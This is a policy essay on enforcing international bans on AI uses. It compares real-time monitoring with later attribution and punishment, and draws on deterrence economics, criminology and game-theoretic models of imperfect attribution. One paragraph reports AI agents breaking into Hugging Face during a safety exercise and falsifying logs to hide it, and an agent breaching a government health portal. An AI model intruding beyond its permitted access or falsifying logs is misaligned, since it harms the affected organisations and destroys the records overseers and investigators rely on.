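# Can punishment after the fact replace real-time monitoring of prohibited AI uses?

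## Two ways to enforce a ban on an AI use

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) can forbid particular uses of AI, such as attacking another state's infrastructure, without limiting who may build it. The parties can enforce a ban on these *prohibited uses* by checking AI use as it happens and stopping violations in progress, or they can wait until harm appears, find out who caused it and punish them. Whether punishment can replace monitoring depends largely on how quickly a violation does its damage compared with how long investigators take to find the culprit and governments take to act.

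Suppose a military unit in one state directs an AI system to break into the network of an electricity company in another state and cut off the power. The system gets into the company's office computers, moves from there to the machines that control the circuit breakers, and opens the breakers. The unit is the *operator*, meaning the person, group or state that directs an AI system in an operation. The *provider* is the company or body that runs the AI model and can keep records of its use. The operator and provider may be strangers, as when the unit rents access under a false name, or the same party, as when a government runs a model in its own data centre.

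*Real-time monitoring* means checking AI use while it happens, early enough to stop it. The provider, or an inspector whom both states accept, examines the requests that reach the model and the actions that follow. If a person or software recognises an attempt to enter a grid's control network, they cut off the session so that the breakers stay closed. The monitor does not need to know at that moment who the operator is, because closing the account has the same effect whoever holds it. The method fails if the monitor mistakes the intrusion for legitimate security testing, which involves many of the same steps, or if the operator runs the model on machines the monitor cannot see.

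Under a system of later punishment, nobody interrupts the attack. The power goes out, and engineers restore it over the following hours or days. Investigators collect the traces the intruder left, and the victim's government works out, perhaps months later, who was responsible. This step is called *attribution*, and its finding comes with a stated degree of confidence. The government may then officially name the party responsible, which is called *public attribution*, and bring criminal charges, impose sanctions or retaliate in some other way. The penalty is meant to deter others who consider such an attack and expect the same treatment, but it cannot undo the outage.

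The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the distinction behind these two systems around 1960, in his work on nuclear strategy. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, while *deterrence by denial* discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed. For Snyder, the threat to bomb an invader's homeland was punishment, and an army strong enough to hold the disputed territory was denial. An operator who expects a monitor to cut the session short has little reason to begin, but one who expects only sanctions may go ahead if the gain looks larger than the likely penalty. In practice the two overlap, since a monitor's records also help investigators afterwards. Some forms of denial don't involve monitoring AI, such as breakers that only an engineer on site can operate.

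### What an attribution names

Attribution can mean identifying the machine, the model, the operator or the responsible state, and governments and journalists do not always make clear which they mean.

The machine is the computer from which the commands reached the grid. Investigators often find it first, because the victim's network records the addresses that connected to it. But the computer's owner may be innocent, because attackers commonly route their traffic through rented servers or through computers they have hijacked in third countries.

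The model is the AI system that produced the commands. Once investigators identify it, they know which provider may hold records of the session. They still have to find the culprit, since a popular model has many users. If anyone can download and run the model, there may be no provider with records.

Investigators must next identify the operator, and then the responsible state, meaning the government that ordered the operation or otherwise answers for it in law. Under the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A military unit is an organ of its state, so in the grid case, proving who the operator was also proves which state is responsible. State responsibility is harder to prove for a criminal gang with contacts in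 an intelligence service, because investigators may know every member by name and still lack proof that any official gave an order.

Punishment requires identifying the operator or the responsible state. Criminal prosecution requires tracing the use to a named person, and sanctions or retaliation against a government require knowing which state was responsible. A machine or a model cannot be punished, so identifying it is useful only if it helps to identify someone who can be. A partial exception arises if an agreement puts duties on providers, such as refusing requests to attack infrastructure. Identifying the model may then be enough to penalise a provider that neglected those duties.

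This scheme works poorly when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do something nobody ordered. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In such cases, investigators can identify the machine, the model and the company that set the agents running without finding anyone who chose the intrusion. Whether anyone should then be penalized depends on whether the ban covers carelessness as well as intent. The falsified logs are a separate problem, because investigators rely on logs at every level of attribution.

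### Five clocks

Comparing the two systems means comparing delays. Five clocks start when the operation starts, and they measure the time until:

1. most of the harm has occurred;
2. somebody detects the violation;
3. the victim or its allies identify the culprit privately;
4. a government names the culprit publicly;
5. a penalty takes effect.

The first clock simplifies the *harm timeline*, which describes how an operation's harm accumulates from its start and when most of it has occurred. The *attribution delay* is the time from an operation's start to its attribution. This term can refer to the third clock or the fourth, so it is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the attribution was private or public.

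A violation can be detected before or after it causes harm. An intruder may have access to an electricity company's network for months before touching a breaker, which gives a defender time to notice the intrusion before any blackout. If a blackout does happen, it is obvious within seconds, but it can look like an equipment fault, and the violation remains undetected until somebody establishes that an intruder caused it.

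The gap between private and public attribution is often deliberate. A government that knows the culprit may keep quiet to avoid revealing how it found out or to avoid a dispute. It can even retaliate in secret, without ever publicly naming the culprit. A secret penalty may still deter the culprit from trying again, but it won't deter other operators because they don't know about it.

Real-time monitoring is an attempt to stop the second clock before the first. With later punishment, the first clock may run out before the others, which is tolerable when the damage can be repaired or compensated. A factory that loses two days' production in a blackout can recover the money. If patients die because a hospital's backup generator fails, the blackout has done *irreversible harm*, which no later repair, payment or penalty can undo. A penalty can then only help to prevent the next case.

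### Why states might prefer attribution

Attribution requires no standing access to another state's AI use, because the victim can examine its own damaged network and draw on its own intelligence services. It also leaves lawful users alone until something has gone wrong. Monitoring is more intrusive and harder to carry out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that inspections require physical access to data centres, and that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult because the monitor must first know of them all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that checks without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and hinder innovation, but says national intelligence work may be feasible for one state acting alone. Mistrust also makes monitoring harder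 to agree on. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Attribution can also depend on foreign cooperation, since a victim whose best evidence is in a foreign provider's records needs help from that provider or its government, but it needs that help only once, after an incident.

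### Agreements in force in late 2026

Baker and colleagues define *verification* as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. As of early December 2026, neither the arrangements between the United States and China nor the accord between the White House and American AI companies combined a ban on a use of AI with verification of that ban.

The clearest ban dates from November 2024, when the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, as the Los Angeles Times recounts. The ban is specific but narrow, and doesn't cover an attack on a power grid, for example. The two governments set up no inspections.

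Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Even if both militaries kept to this, it would not protect the grid, because it restricts how much a military may leave to the machine without putting any targets off limits. In the example, a military unit gave the order, so a human was involved from the start.

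Its status is also uncertain. No written statement released after the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). The Czech outlet Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but mentioned no concrete limits on military systems. Washington has not said whether one approval for a whole operation would count as human involvement or whether a commander must confirm each strike, a question the same article raises. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

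Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be, give a date for them, or explain how the two countries would apply them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The existing written arrangements come from Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026 and provide only for communication between the two countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text beside a Chinese one, and the White House text differs mainly in calling the technology super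 intelligence. Neither text prohibits any use of AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Of the two, the incident channel has more bearing on enforcement, but much of it was still undefined when the governments announced it. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date, and that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two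 would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, included both deliberate attacks using AI and research accidents among the incidents the channel might handle. A call after an accidental blackout could help the victim identify the source sooner and perhaps prevent retaliation, but if the other state had attacked deliberately, the officials answering the call would represent the attacker.

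The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to verification, but it is voluntary and its parties are companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending the 3 December meeting on implementing it. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

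One stated purpose of the controls is to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". That describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face better than the grid attack, where the model would be doing what its operator asked. A company's controls might still catch such an operator if the company chose to look. But each company hires its own auditor, no Chinese company is among the six, and the published milestones do not give any foreign government access to the auditors' findings.

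## What a would-be violator weighs

No agreement in force would stop an attack on a power grid in progress, so a government considering such an attack has only later penalties to fear. Economists usually analyse such a choice with the model in *Crime and Punishment*, where Gary Becker (1968) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders can have ordinary motives but differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose.

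Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence (including any satisfaction it brings), f is the punishment converted into money, p is the chance of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a given income. A convicted offender keeps Y minus f, and one who escapes conviction keeps all of Y. If the offender is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, the expression reduces to Y − pf. The threat of punishment then deters the offence when pf is larger than Y.

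Becker's single p covers several events that must all happen. As the criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, points out, the certainty of punishment is a product of separate chances: that the police catch the offender, that prosecutors then bring charges, that a court convicts, and so on. For a banned AI use, somebody must detect the violation, identify the right culprit and impose a penalty. The penalty may also arrive years later, which makes it count for less today. With those additions, the threat deters a risk-neutral operator if

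G < d × a × s × F ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

G is how much more the operator gains from the violation than from its best lawful alternative. The chance of detection is d, the chance of correct attribution after detection is a, and the chance of punishment after attribution is s. F is the size of the penalty, t is its delay in years, and r is the annual rate at which the operator discounts the future.

Suppose a government values a blackout in the neighbouring state at 10, in whatever units it uses to compare gains and losses. It puts the chance of detection at 0.5, of correct attribution at 0.6 and of punishment at 0.3. It therefore expects to be punished in about one case in eleven (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09). To deter it, the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ 0.09, or about 111, which is more than eleven times the gain. If the penalty takes three years to arrive and the government discounts at 10% a year, the figure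 rises by a factor of 1.1³ to about 148.

### Which factor matters most

Doubling any of the three chances halves the penalty needed, so in proportional terms they matter equally. They differ in how far they can rise. Starting from the example with its three-year delay, perfecting one factor at a time gives these results:

| Change | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 148 |
| Penalty arrives at once | 111 |
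| Attribution certain (0.6 to 1) | 89 |
| Detection certain (0.5 to 1) | 74 |
| Punishment certain (0.3 to 1) | 44 |

The chance of punishment matters most here because it is the lowest of the three probabilities. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the required penalty to about 111, as much as removing the three-year delay would. Better forensics would help less in this example than a firmer commitment to act on what investigators find. With other numbers, the order could change. If the victim almost never noticed violations, detection would matter most.

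A larger penalty can substitute for a higher chance of being caught. Becker showed that for a risk-neutral offender, raising the punishment by a given percentage deters exactly as much as raising the chance of conviction by the same percentage. A cautious government would be deterred more by a 10% chance of losing 100 than by a 50% chance of losing 20, even though the average loss is 10 in both cases, and the reverse is true for a government that likes to gamble. Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty deters more than severity, and that in his model this is true only if offenders like risk. A cautious state might therefore respond more to severe penalties than a typical burglar does.

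But severe punishment also burdens the punisher. Becker observed that a fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, because the money only changes hands, whereas imprisonment hurts the prisoner and also costs everyone else money. Trade sanctions resemble imprisonment because they also hurt exporters and consumers in the country that imposes them. A government that threatens a much larger F may therefore have a smaller s, because the operator doubts that the government will accept the harm of carrying out the threat.

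### What delay does to the threat

Discounting is the mildest effect of delay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the penalty needed for deterrence doubles only after a little over seven years. Delay also changes the other terms in the inequality, and those effects can be larger.

The violator enjoys the gain until punishment arrives. If the intruder's access to the grid yields a further 2 a year until the penalty ends it, a three-year delay adds about 5 to the original gain of 10. This raises the penalty needed from 148 to about 221. Some gains also make later punishment harder, as when a government uses a blackout to seize territory and then negotiates while occupying it.

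Investigators who start late are less likely to attribute a violation correctly, because companies overwrite old logs, engineers rebuild damaged machines, and the owners of rented servers wipe them for the next customer. New evidence sometimes appears years after the event, since an intelligence service may recruit a source or intercept a boast, but the operator can hope that it won't.

The leader who orders the attack may expect to govern for only a few more years, even if the state lasts for centuries. If that leader sees an even chance of being out of office before the penalty arrives, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, the penalty counts for half as much and must reach about 296 to deter the attack. Personal penalties such as criminal charges avoid some of this problem because they still apply after the leader leaves office.

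The victim may also lose the will to punish. Before an attack, it wants everyone to believe that it will retaliate. Afterwards, retaliation can't undo the damage, it costs money and risks escalation, and the victim's government may by then want a trade deal with the attacker. Lawyers and economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, discusses it in *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016) as one of the arguments against rules that act only after harm. A would-be violator who foresees this will take the threat less seriously from the start.

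### What criminologists have found

Studies of crime broadly support the emphasis on certainty, though in a narrower sense than the inequality might suggest. Nagin concludes that the certainty of *apprehension* deters crime, but that there is little evidence about the effect of later steps, such as the chance of a prison sentence after arrest. Arrest deters partly because it can itself bring disapproval from friends and family and damage a person's standing.

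Lengthening already long sentences seems to achieve little. Nagin finds five studies of imprisonment most convincing. Two of them, one in Florida and one across the United States, examined young people as they became liable to adult penalties, and neither found a clear drop in offending. A third found no effect from longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. California's "three strikes" law, the subject of the fourth, threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence. It cut arrests among people with two strikes by about 20%, but probably at a cost well above the value of the crimes avoided. In the fifth, a randomised trial, a high chance of a short spell in jail was a strong incentive to pay overdue fines. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, concludes that even draconian punishment deters poorly when offenders see only a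 slim chance of being caught. Threatening a penalty of 148 to make up for a 9% chance of paying it is therefore less promising than the arithmetic implies.

In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) also treats certainty as the most important factor, but he describes the effects as modest. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also reports an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. In the grid example, the chance of being caught and correctly identified is exactly 30%, and the chance of being punished is far lower.

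Tyler stresses that deterrence depends on the risk people perceive of being caught and punished. When police publicised a crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell, then returned to their old level as drivers learned that the real risk was still low. Violations of an AI prohibition could similarly fall and then rise again if a government boasted of its skill at attribution but other operators then saw violators go unpunished.

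Much of the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime concerns police officers who are visible before a crime. Nagin calls officers "apprehension agents" when they catch offenders afterwards and "sentinels" when their presence discourages the attempt, and he considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, changed less. In an American randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols at high-crime locations cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. There is much less evidence that catching offenders after the crime deters others. A sentinel is more like a real-time monitor than an investigator, so these findings support later punishment less than the slogan "certainty matters most" suggests.

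Researchers know least about the speed of punishment. Tyler ranks it second, ahead of severity, but Nagin notes that few have studied it and that even its theoretical effect is ambiguous. People always gain by postponing a fine, though they may reasonably want to get a prison term over with. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, by Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which immediate and long-delayed punishment both deterred better than punishment after a moderate delay.

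The best field evidence comes from speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) first studied the system's launch, when missing approvals and then a backlog delayed some tickets by up to three months. They later had staff process 11,250 more tickets in random order, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. Drivers who received a ticket became 34% to 44% less likely to speed, and the researchers detected no robust difference between quick and slow tickets. But when a ticket took four weeks or more, the rate of on-time payment fell by 7% to 9%. Dušek and Traxler think drivers took a slow ticket as a sign that the town would also be slow to pursue an unpaid fine.

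The payment result matched specialists' predictions, but the speeding result contradicted them. In the same researchers' survey of economists and criminologists who publish on crime, 48% thought the speed of punishment played a major role in deterrence, though 35% knew of no evidence on it. The Czech result is a limited guide to international enforcement because most of the fines were about $40, the delays lasted months rather than years, and the drivers had already received tickets, whereas a ban must also deter operators who have not yet been punished. Still, the result suggests that delay may weaken deterrence more by making enforcement look weak than by leading people to discount a later penalty. Prompt tickets also made drivers slow down sooner. Similarly, an operator that keeps attacking until it is penalized does more damage the longer the penalty takes.

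### From drivers to states

Tyler wrote his review for a US defence project on strategic deterrence, but the studies it covers are of individuals and groups within a society. We can't apply the effect sizes to states, but we can apply some of the reasoning. Tyler reports that deterrence works better against economically motivated crimes, such as burglary, than against crimes committed in the heat of the moment. A military unit that spends months preparing to enter a grid has time to calculate, so in that respect it is more like a burglar. Terrorist groups are a harder case, since Tyler finds that people are not usually driven to join them by costs and benefits.

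Other conditions that help the police are missing between states. No police patrol a foreign military's server rooms. An arrested person may lose a job and friends before any trial, but an intelligence officer named by a foreign government may lose nothing at home, so identification without a penalty probably deters a state less than it deters a citizen. Governments also weigh trade and alliances when deciding, case by case, whether to punish one another, so the chance of punishment is harder for an operator to estimate and easier to dismiss. The inequality covers only one decision, and a state that expects to face the same rivals for decades has further reasons for restraint.

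### Rules before harm, or liability after it

Domestic law has long faced a similar choice between safety rules and liability, meaning a duty to pay for harm after it happens. In 1977 the American economist Donald Wittman described it as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. A state can check how fast people drive (an input) or make them pay for the accidents they cause (outputs). In Wittman's analysis, much depends on which costs less to monitor. For the grid attack, the inputs are the requests to the AI model and the output is the blackout. A blackout is far easier to see than one hostile session among millions of ordinary ones. But a driver is usually still at the scene of an accident, whereas the attacker may be thousands of kilometres away, so much of the money saved by monitoring outputs would be spent on identifying the attacker.

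Punishment can also come before any harm occurs. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies enforcement methods partly by the stage at which they act. A speeding fine punishes a dangerous act whether or not anyone crashes. An agreement could make it a violation to enter a grid's control network, even if the intruder never tampers with a breaker, though the victim would still have to notice the intrusion.

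Nine years earlier, Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine which approach works better.

Liability has an advantage when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than a regulator does, because they can choose their own precautions. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur* attributes this argument to Logue. The argument is weak for deliberate attacks, since the operator understands the harm and wants it. It applies better to providers, which know their own safeguards and could decide how to meet a duty to refuse requests for help with attacks. A monitor, by contrast, may mistake a security test for an attack.

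A company with few assets has little to lose from a judgment it can't pay in full. The same problem arises if a banned use can do more harm than any penalty could match, or if the violator can't be made to pay for some other reason. This problem favours stopping the use beforehand.

The chance that a violator will escape suit also favours acting beforehand. In domestic law, victims may not know who harmed them, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. Between states, a violator must be detected, identified and punished, and the chance of all three was 9% in the example. No court can compel every state to appear before it, so even a violator identified beyond doubt may escape.

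Administrative cost is the clearest argument for punishing a deliberate AI attack after the fact. A liability system spends money only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must inspect everyone. An AI monitor would have to examine enormous numbers of lawful requests to find a few prohibited ones. If attacks are rare, investigating each one is likely to be cheaper, even when an investigation takes years.

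Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that when courts make mistakes in judging firms after the fact, firms can't predict their liability and hold back from useful work, so standards set in advance may work better. For example, an AI provider that feared blame for someone else's attack might refuse legitimate security testers. With clear minimum safeguards, it would know what it had to do.

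The companion paper *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack information, and liability gives too little incentive to take care because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. For AI, this favours modest checks on use, backed by penalties for violations that get past them. However, the model concerns accidents, and an operator who means to cause a blackout will also look for ways around the checks.

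## What happens when the wrong party may be blamed

The calculations so far include only one kind of mistake, in which investigators let the violator escape. Investigators may also blame a party uninvolved in the attack, and that possibility changes how every suspect behaves.

Suppose that only two states could plausibly have attacked a country's power grid. Past cases suggest that state A is behind 80% of such attacks and state B behind 20%. Investigators find code that points to B, and evidence of this kind is right 80% of the time, whichever state is guilty. It is tempting to conclude that B is guilty with 80% confidence. But out of 100 attacks, A carries out 80, and the evidence wrongly points to B in 16 of them. B carries out 20, and the evidence correctly points to B in 16 of those. The odds are therefore even. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence,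 gives the same answer:

P(B guilty) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

If the code had pointed to A, confidence in A's guilt would be 94%. A second, independent clue of the same quality pointing to B would raise confidence in B's guilt from 50% to 80%.

If A becomes more aggressive and accounts for 90% of attacks, B is guilty only 31% of the time when the code points to B. B's attacks are now harder to attribute, even though B is no better at hiding than before. Public opinion may add to the effect. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty just after a cyberattack encourages people to blame familiar enemies.

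### A model with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem as a game between one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to strike. That attacker knows how much it would gain, but the defender does not. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence about a possible attack, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. Based on this signal, the defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

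The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. In a *detection failure*, the defender mistakes an attack for normal activity or an ordinary fault. Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence while the Stuxnet worm was damaging their nuclear centrifuges. In a *false alarm*, the defender sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 the US Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the activity was a test commissioned by its Michigan branch. In a *misidentification*, the attack is real but the evidence points to the wrong party. In 1998 the US Defense Department suspected Iraq of intrusions that came through Abu Dhabi and sent a strike team there. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

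The defender gains y by punishing a guilty attacker and loses 1 − y by punishing an innocent one. If β is its confidence that a particular suspect is guilty, it retaliates when

β > 1 − y

When y is 0.25, penalizing the wrong party hurts the defender three times as much as penalizing the right one helps, so the defender needs to be more than 75% confident that a suspect is guilty before penalizing it. The defender calculates this confidence, β, with Bayes' rule, using the signal and how often each suspect attacks.

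An attacker compares its gain, G, with the *extra* risk of punishment that attacking brings. If the penalty costs it F (which the paper sets at 1), it attacks when

G > (P₁ − P₀) × F

P₁ is the chance that a state is punished if it attacks, and P₀ is the chance that it is punished if it holds back. A state that expects to be blamed for others' attacks has less reason to refrain from its own. In the earlier grid example, the government expected a 9% chance of punishment if it attacked. If it also expected a 3% chance of punishment when it had not attacked, only the difference of 6 percentage points would deter it. The penalty needed to deter it would rise from 111 to about 167, even with no delay.

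These two rules make each attacker's behaviour depend on the others'. When A attacks more often, the defender suspects A more after any alarm and suspects everyone else less. B then runs a smaller risk of retaliation, so it attacks more too, even if it isn't cooperating with A. The effect is limited because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubled its rate of attack, each would remain at least as suspect as before. But if a defender watches only its most aggressive rival, the others can attack with less risk of retaliation.

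Some attackers forge evidence to shift the blame to someone else. American authorities believe that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in a cyberattack during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the most attractive parties to impersonate are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify, because the defender normally has good reason to trust evidence against them.

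Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would always want to punish an attacker if it were certain of the attacker's guilt. Real victims may not always want to, so deterrence is probably weaker in practice than in the model.

### Better evidence can mean more attacks

Governments tend to assume that any improvement in attribution strengthens deterrence. In the model, this depends on the kind of improvement:

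| Improvement | Effect on attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Fewer, or no change | The defender trusts each alarm more and acts on it more often |
| Better detection, with identification as good as before | Fewer, or no change | A larger share of alarms is real |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprit is clear | Fewer, or no change | The defender punishes more guilty parties without blaming more innocent ones |
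| Missing an attack instead of misidentifying the attacker | Fewer, or no change | Confusing cases no longer cast doubt on clear ones |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprit is unclear | Sometimes more | The new cases make other evidence less reliable |
| Refining evidence that already leads to retaliation | Sometimes more | The defender hesitates when the refined clue is missing |

One of the paper's examples shows how extra detection can backfire. Iran is defending against possible attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% confident of who attacked. It misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but the Saudi attacks it detects are equally likely to look Israeli or Saudi. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76% chance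 of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

Iran now learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. If both countries kept attacking at their old rates, an attack that looks Saudi would have only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. This lowers the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well. Both countries end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

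Better evidence can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. In another example, the United States retaliates two times in three when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea takes 25% of its opportunities to attack. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, though they can find it in only a quarter of its attacks. They are certain of North Korea's guilt when they find the code, but they now suspect a false alarm when they don't. In those cases the United States retaliates only one time in three, so North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33%.

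Records kept by AI providers could have a similar side effect, helping operators who run models on their own machines. If investigators came to expect a matching record at some provider, they might hesitate when they found none. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga recommends improving detection and identification together.

### Committing in advance

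A defender can reduce the time-inconsistency problem by binding itself beforehand, for example through a military doctrine that its commanders must follow. When Baliga and colleagues add such a commitment to their model, no attacker strikes more often than before, and some strike less. The defender retaliates more often after some signals, generally the most informative ones, but may retaliate less often after ambiguous ones.

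In their illustration, an ambiguous signal is equally likely whether or not anyone has attacked. If the defender can't commit in advance to a retaliation policy, it retaliates half the time after either this signal or a much stronger one. If it can commit, it ignores the ambiguous signal and retaliates three times in four after the strong one, and attacks become less frequent. Retaliating after the ambiguous signal doesn't deter attacks, because attacking doesn't make that signal more likely. This counts against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, two American writers on cyberwar, to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory.

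Announcing a policy is not the same as being bound by it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study a defender that can boast about its power to retaliate but can't prove it. Cyber weapons often rely on flaws that nobody else has noticed, so demonstrating one tells the adversary what to repair. Their working paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), begins with a simpler game in which the attacker already knows the defender's strength. If attribution is good enough, the attacker strikes with probability

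π₂w ÷ (π₁r + π₂w)

An attack raises an alarm with probability π₁, and a false alarm occurs with probability π₂. The defender gains r from retaliating correctly and loses w from retaliating by mistake. With π₁ at 0.9, r at 0.5 and w at 1, raising the false-alarm rate π₂ from 10% to 30% increases the attack rate from 18% to 40%.

When only the defender knows its own strength, its signals can't be fully truthful, because weak defenders would also claim to be strong if attackers believed every such claim. Partly informative claims can still deter some attacks. In one equilibrium, strong defenders always claim to be strong, weak ones sometimes bluff, and the attacker strikes less often than if it ignored the claims. Under other conditions, the defender gains by luring the attacker into striking more often, partly because the defender's retaliation then falls on an innocent party less often. A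 government's warnings about AI attacks may therefore not be meant to prevent them. A treaty with published terms can't prove a party's strength either, but it makes clearer when the parties are supposed to act.

### When a victim says nothing

A cyberattack victim may know who attacked it and still keep quiet. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice as a "blame game" between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is *vulnerable* if blame would hurt it, for instance because the victim can strike back or because exposure would damage the attacker's standing abroad. The victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

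A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always blames it. Blaming an invulnerable attacker only makes the victim look weak, so a victim that knows this speaks up only if silence would cost it more, usually through public anger. A victim that is unsure relies on its estimate, v, of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, and assigns blame when

v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Suppose a victim loses 6 by blaming an attacker that can't be hurt, gains 4 by blaming one that can, and loses 1 by staying silent. It then needs to be 50% confident that the attacker can be hurt before blaming it. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 4, it needs only 20% confidence. The basic game assumes the accused is always guilty, but public anger could plausibly also lower how sure the victim needs to be of an attacker's guilt before blaming it.

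Syria did not accuse Israel after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. This fits the model if Syria knew it could not respond effectively. The United States did blame Russia for stealing Democratic Party emails in 2016 as public pressure grew, although President Barack Obama doubted that shame would influence Russia.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely gains by improving its own attribution. An attacker that existing penalties don't hurt will strike however good the evidence is, so the victim must reduce the attacker's gain or find a penalty that does hurt. The Stimson Center (2025), a research organisation in Washington, likewise sees cyber deterrence mainly as a question of political resolve. Better attribution on both sides can still help keep the peace, because a state that can't tell who is attacking it may decide to strike first.

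When a government doesn't say who was behind a cyberattack, others sometimes do. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, examined 82 incidents from a database of state-sponsored cyber operations between 2016 and early 2018. Somebody publicly attributed 70 of them. In 48 cases the attribution came only from private companies and news organisations, and in 15 it came only from governments. These figures probably overstate how often victims or others speak up, since a public database can't include attacks that everyone kept secret.

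### Are large attacks easier to attribute?

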